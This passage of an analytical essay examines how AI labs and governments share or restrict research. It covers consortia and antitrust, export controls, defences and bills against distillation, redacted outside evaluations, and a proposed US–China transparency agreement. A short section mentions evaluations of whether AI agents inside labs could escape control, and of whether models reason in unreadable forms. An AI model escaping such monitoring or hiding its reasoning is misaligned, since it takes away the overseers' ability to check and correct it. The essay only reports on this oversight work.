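Universities and small companies would lose as well, and the members would lose whatever follow-on research those outsiders would have done. Some evidence also suggests that members of such groups do less research. In 1987 fourteen American chip makers founded Sematech, a research consortium that the government helped fund, largely in response to Japanese competition. Irwin and Klenow later estimated that it led members to cut their total research spending by around $300 million a year. They interpreted the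 cut mainly as a saving on duplicated work, which would benefit the members. Duplicated work may be less wasteful in AI, since two labs that try the same thing separately sometimes find different answers.

Antitrust law makes such a club risky in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A 1984 law on joint research reduced the risk by requiring courts to weigh a venture's benefits against its harms. Under the same law, partners who notify the government in advance owe only actual damages, rather than triple, if they lose a lawsuit. The protection generally doesn't cover exchanging information about prices, costs or sales that the research doesn't need.

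Sharing a safety technique would probably be easy to defend under competition law. It would be much harder to defend a pact in which the largest labs pooled their training methods and shut out smaller competitors, or one in which they agreed to publish less. A sharing club works by excluding outsiders, and that exclusion is the feature most likely to draw legal scrutiny.

Labs have so far tried narrower exchanges. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal to test each other's models for dangerous behaviour, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Testing a rival's model shows where it fails but not how to build it, so each lab gives away little, and the exchange does little to correct a one-way flow of methods.

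### State limits on publication

Governments have considered restricting publication before. In 1982, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was using open science to build weapons, and the Defense Department had about 100 papers withdrawn from an engineering conference in San Diego. The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel agreed that the Soviet Union had gained a lot from Western technology but found that universities and open scientific communication had contributed very little to that gain.

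The panel compared security by secrecy with "security by accomplishment", in which a country stays ahead by doing better research. To do that, its researchers need free criticism and quick access to each other's results. Controls would slow the leader's own science to block a minor source of leaks.

Corson's panel did accept limits for a small grey area, if a technology met all of these conditions:

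- It was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had identifiable direct military uses, or it had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or other sources were friendly countries with equally good controls.

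Frontier AI arguably meets the first three, with China in place of the Soviet Union. It mostly fails the last, because Chinese labs also publish many of the methods. A ban on American papers about efficient attention, for example, would achieve little because anyone can download DeepSeek's paper on the subject for free.

But the general argument is weaker for AI than it was for Soviet weapons. In the two-lab model, publishing improves the publisher's relative position only if *a* is below about 0.1. A value that low may have fit a Soviet factory reading an American physics paper, but it fits Alibaba poorly. "Security by accomplishment" can still work against a rival that learns well from published research if the publisher has other advantages, such as far more chips.

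President Reagan adopted the panel's main idea in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". The government should restrict federally funded fundamental research only by classifying it, unless a statute requires other controls. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed the policy in November 2001.

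The directive protects universities much more than companies such as OpenAI, which mostly fund their own research and keep much of it proprietary. American export regulations make a similar distinction. With some exceptions, they don't apply to published information, or to research that people intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions on. An AI training method can therefore fall under the export rules while a company keeps it secret, but no longer be covered once the company posts it publicly.

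The US government has mostly tried to control model weights and access to chips rather than published research. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule covering the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted open weights, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. The main new export measure of late 2026 concerns remote access to advanced chips. In the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the measure as closing a loophole.

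Officials can also restrict who may use a model. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly told Anthropic to get an individual licence before letting any foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees, use either of two models. This account comes from a Cloud Security Alliance note linked in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026). Such an order doesn't restrict publication, but it could harm a lab more than a publication rule would, because it stops some of the lab's research staff from using the models.

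### Measures against distillation

Restricting papers does nothing about distillation, which needs only a model's answers. The quickest measures have come from the companies. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes defences that Anthropic announced in October:

- Customers can no longer edit the history of a conversation in ways that helped them extract the model's reasoning, and older models can't reach newer models' reasoning.
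- A two-stage system looks for bulk extraction, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%.
- Suspected distillers face smaller quotas, bans, and charges for some requests that return nothing useful.

Anthropic says the defences cut the amount of reasoning that outsiders can extract by 90–99%. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts. It admits that it lost revenue and that legitimate users may suffer. Even a very low error rate can matter here. If 1,000 of a million accounts were distilling, and the system caught them all while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged accounts would belong to innocent customers. (Later checks could clear some of them.)

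Anthropic also asked other American companies to adopt similar defences, because distillers would otherwise move to less protected models. Moonshot's reported switch to Google's and Meta's models in November suggests Anthropic was right. According to Zhou, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has suggested that such defences could make government action less urgent.

Some members of Congress also want penalties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026 as part of an export-control package, according to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026). As Hansen describes the bill, the secretary of state would identify organisations that extract model capabilities without permission. A committee of officials would then vote on whether to add each one to the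 Entity List. Organisations on the list can receive American exports only under licence.

The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Zhou reports that as of October the government had not put any Chinese labs on the Entity List for distillation.

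Critics of the bill object to its definition of distillation, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮*, a report from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026). The definition relies heavily on whether someone broke a company's terms of service, which differ between companies and change often, so a private contract could determine who faces federal penalties. The critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each organisation, since the government might otherwise depend on claims from the accused lab's competitors.

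Z.ai, also called Zhipu, has been on the Entity List since January 2025 for reasons other than distillation, but Anthropic still traced one of the summer's distillation campaigns to it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, notes that a federal agency called Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. Listing may have made chips harder for Zhipu to get, but it evidently didn't stop the company from distilling or from building a strong model.

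A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance for companies. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between open models. One sponsor, the Republican Pat Harrigan, says in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) that China may prefer to stay 6 to 12 months behind at 5–10% of the cost, then "leapfrog" the United States when the American market falters. Most recent measurements show a shorter lag. The leapfrog is also hard to reconcile with absorptive capacity, because a country that had relied mainly on copied answers would lack the experience to take the lead. The stronger Chinese labs could perhaps do it, but they already do a lot of their own research.

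Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic asked for tighter export controls in July, citing distillation. Chip controls limit a lab's ability to use what it learns, however it learned it. Enforcing them therefore doesn't require proving who copied what, but they also restrict research that doesn't draw on American models.

Other proposals would limit the flow back to the United States. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October, would ban federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A Senate defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using a long list of Chinese models, along with "derivative" models that developers made from them by further training or distillation. That wording could cover Cursor's Composer 2, which started from Kimi weights, and might also cover NVIDIA's models trained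 on R1's answers.

These bans are mainly for security. But a contractor that stops using Chinese weights also loses some of the best free research available to it, while Chinese labs keep what they have learned from American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which could further reduce what American developers learn from Chinese ones.

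### Outside evaluators and trade secrets

Secrecy towards rivals also limits what the public can learn about risk. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people familiar with the talks said that both companies privately insisted on strict control until at least 5 October. Under one proposal, lab employees would watch the evaluators work. A third person told Reuters that the details labs most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

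Stan reports that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed by 8 October. The company still reserves the right to review and approve reports by firms new to its models. By contrast, one contract that Reuters saw lets evaluators publish confidential details without the lab's consent.

On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms for METR, the non-profit evaluator. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic can't veto a publication, but it can remove information in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)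 explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information".

METR's November assessment shows how much a redacted assessment can leave out. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence for fear of helping rivals. The central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but adds that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers would probably want that analysis most to judge whether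 the acceleration will continue.

Anthropic's fear is partly reasonable. A competitor would learn a great deal from figures on how a leading lab divides its computing power and which uses of AI actually save its researchers time. But every rival can already tell from the headline result that large gains are possible, which was also one of the most valuable things competitors learned from GPT-3.

The review still had some use despite the redactions. Anthropic let METR read a private version of its August risk report, and METR publicly disagreed with part of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have to take more of the review on trust than they would a normal scientific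 paper.

How much a review can disclose depends on its subject. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents inside the companies would escape control. Apart from a few cases that METR flagged, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A lab can describe how it monitors its agents without explaining how it trains them, but an account of how AI speeds up research is nearly a guide to faster research.

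Few redactions can also mean that the evaluators asked cautious questions. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the work behind that report from inside METR. The team had to show that each question was relevant to the risk of misaligned AI. For example, it could ask whether models reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies answered that theirs didn't. But it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training in detail, so it had little chance of finding a problem that nobody had thought of.

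For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the companies' answers. When other people saw the material, they raised many new considerations. Restricting access in this way is part of what makes labs willing to let evaluators in. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with code names for unreleased models at the strictest end.

Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the November assessment at all, and wants Congress to subpoena the full version. A subpoena would let lawmakers see the evidence without giving it directly to competitors. It would also give many more people access to valuable secrets, and a lab that expected a subpoena might share less with the next evaluator.

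### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, released *Plan A* in July 2026. *Plan A* proposes an arms control agreement in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together, so that neither has to cut corners for fear of the other. Its central mechanism is total research transparency. Roughly, anyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. The shared material would include training code, model designs and the curves that show how performance improves with scale. Model weights would stay secret, even from the researchers, and customers' data would remain private.

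Cotra likes the idea because it would make oversight much simpler. Outside scientists could investigate without first proving that each detail mattered. Rules could be less precise, because experts at competing companies would notice if a lab broke the spirit of one and could object immediately. It would also be much harder for a company to build secret loyalties into an AI system that a government or an army relies on. Rivals' ability to read each other's work, which is the problem in a one-way flow, would help enforce the rules.

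Cotra calls the proposal "a very tall order". It would wipe out some of the world's most valuable intellectual property, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to build.

An inspector would have to check that each side's disclosures are both true and complete. Truth is easier to check, because a false result should come out fairly quickly if anyone can rerun the experiment. Checking completeness requires knowing what each side's chips are doing.

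*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check large training runs. Chips would store occasional fingerprints of a model's weights, the developer would hand over a record of the training, and inspectors would test whether the two matched. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If 1% of a country's declared chips were doing secret work and inspectors could recognise it, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. But sampling can't find chips that a government never declared, so inspectors would also need to track where chips go after manufacture.

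Small-scale research is much harder to verify because a useful idea may need only a few chips to test, as the Berkeley reproduction of R1's training effect did. Inspecting data centres would not reliably reveal that a researcher had found a better training rule and told only a few colleagues. A government could therefore disclose its large projects honestly while withholding some of the insights that would improve the next ones.

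The two-lab model can show the effect on the imbalance. Suppose the leader makes 10 advances a year and the follower 4, each absorbs 70% of what the other discloses, and there is no follow-on research.

| Arrangement | Leader's yearly gain | Follower's yearly gain | Yearly change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither discloses | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| Only the leader discloses | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| Both disclose everything | 12.8 | 11 | +1.8 |
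| Both disclose, but the follower hides half | 11.4 | 11 | +0.4 |

Mutual disclosure is clearly better for the leader than one-way disclosure, and it gives the highest total progress. The exchange is still uneven, because the follower receives 7 advances and gives 2.8. The follower also has a reason to cheat, because it loses nothing by hiding half of its work and removes most of the remaining growth in the leader's lead.

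The same rules can also require very different sacrifices from each side, as American negotiators found with Japan in the 1980s. Chinese labs already publish many of their methods, so *Plan A* would require more new disclosure from the closed American labs. On the first day, Chinese researchers would also get access to everything those labs had withheld in previous years, a gain the table leaves out.

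The United States would lose only part of its lead, because it would keep its advantage in computing power, at least at first. Even if both countries had the same methods, the one with more chips could run more experiments and train larger models. The lead would also matter less under *Plan A*, but only if both governments trusted the agreement enough to slow down when their scientists asked them to.
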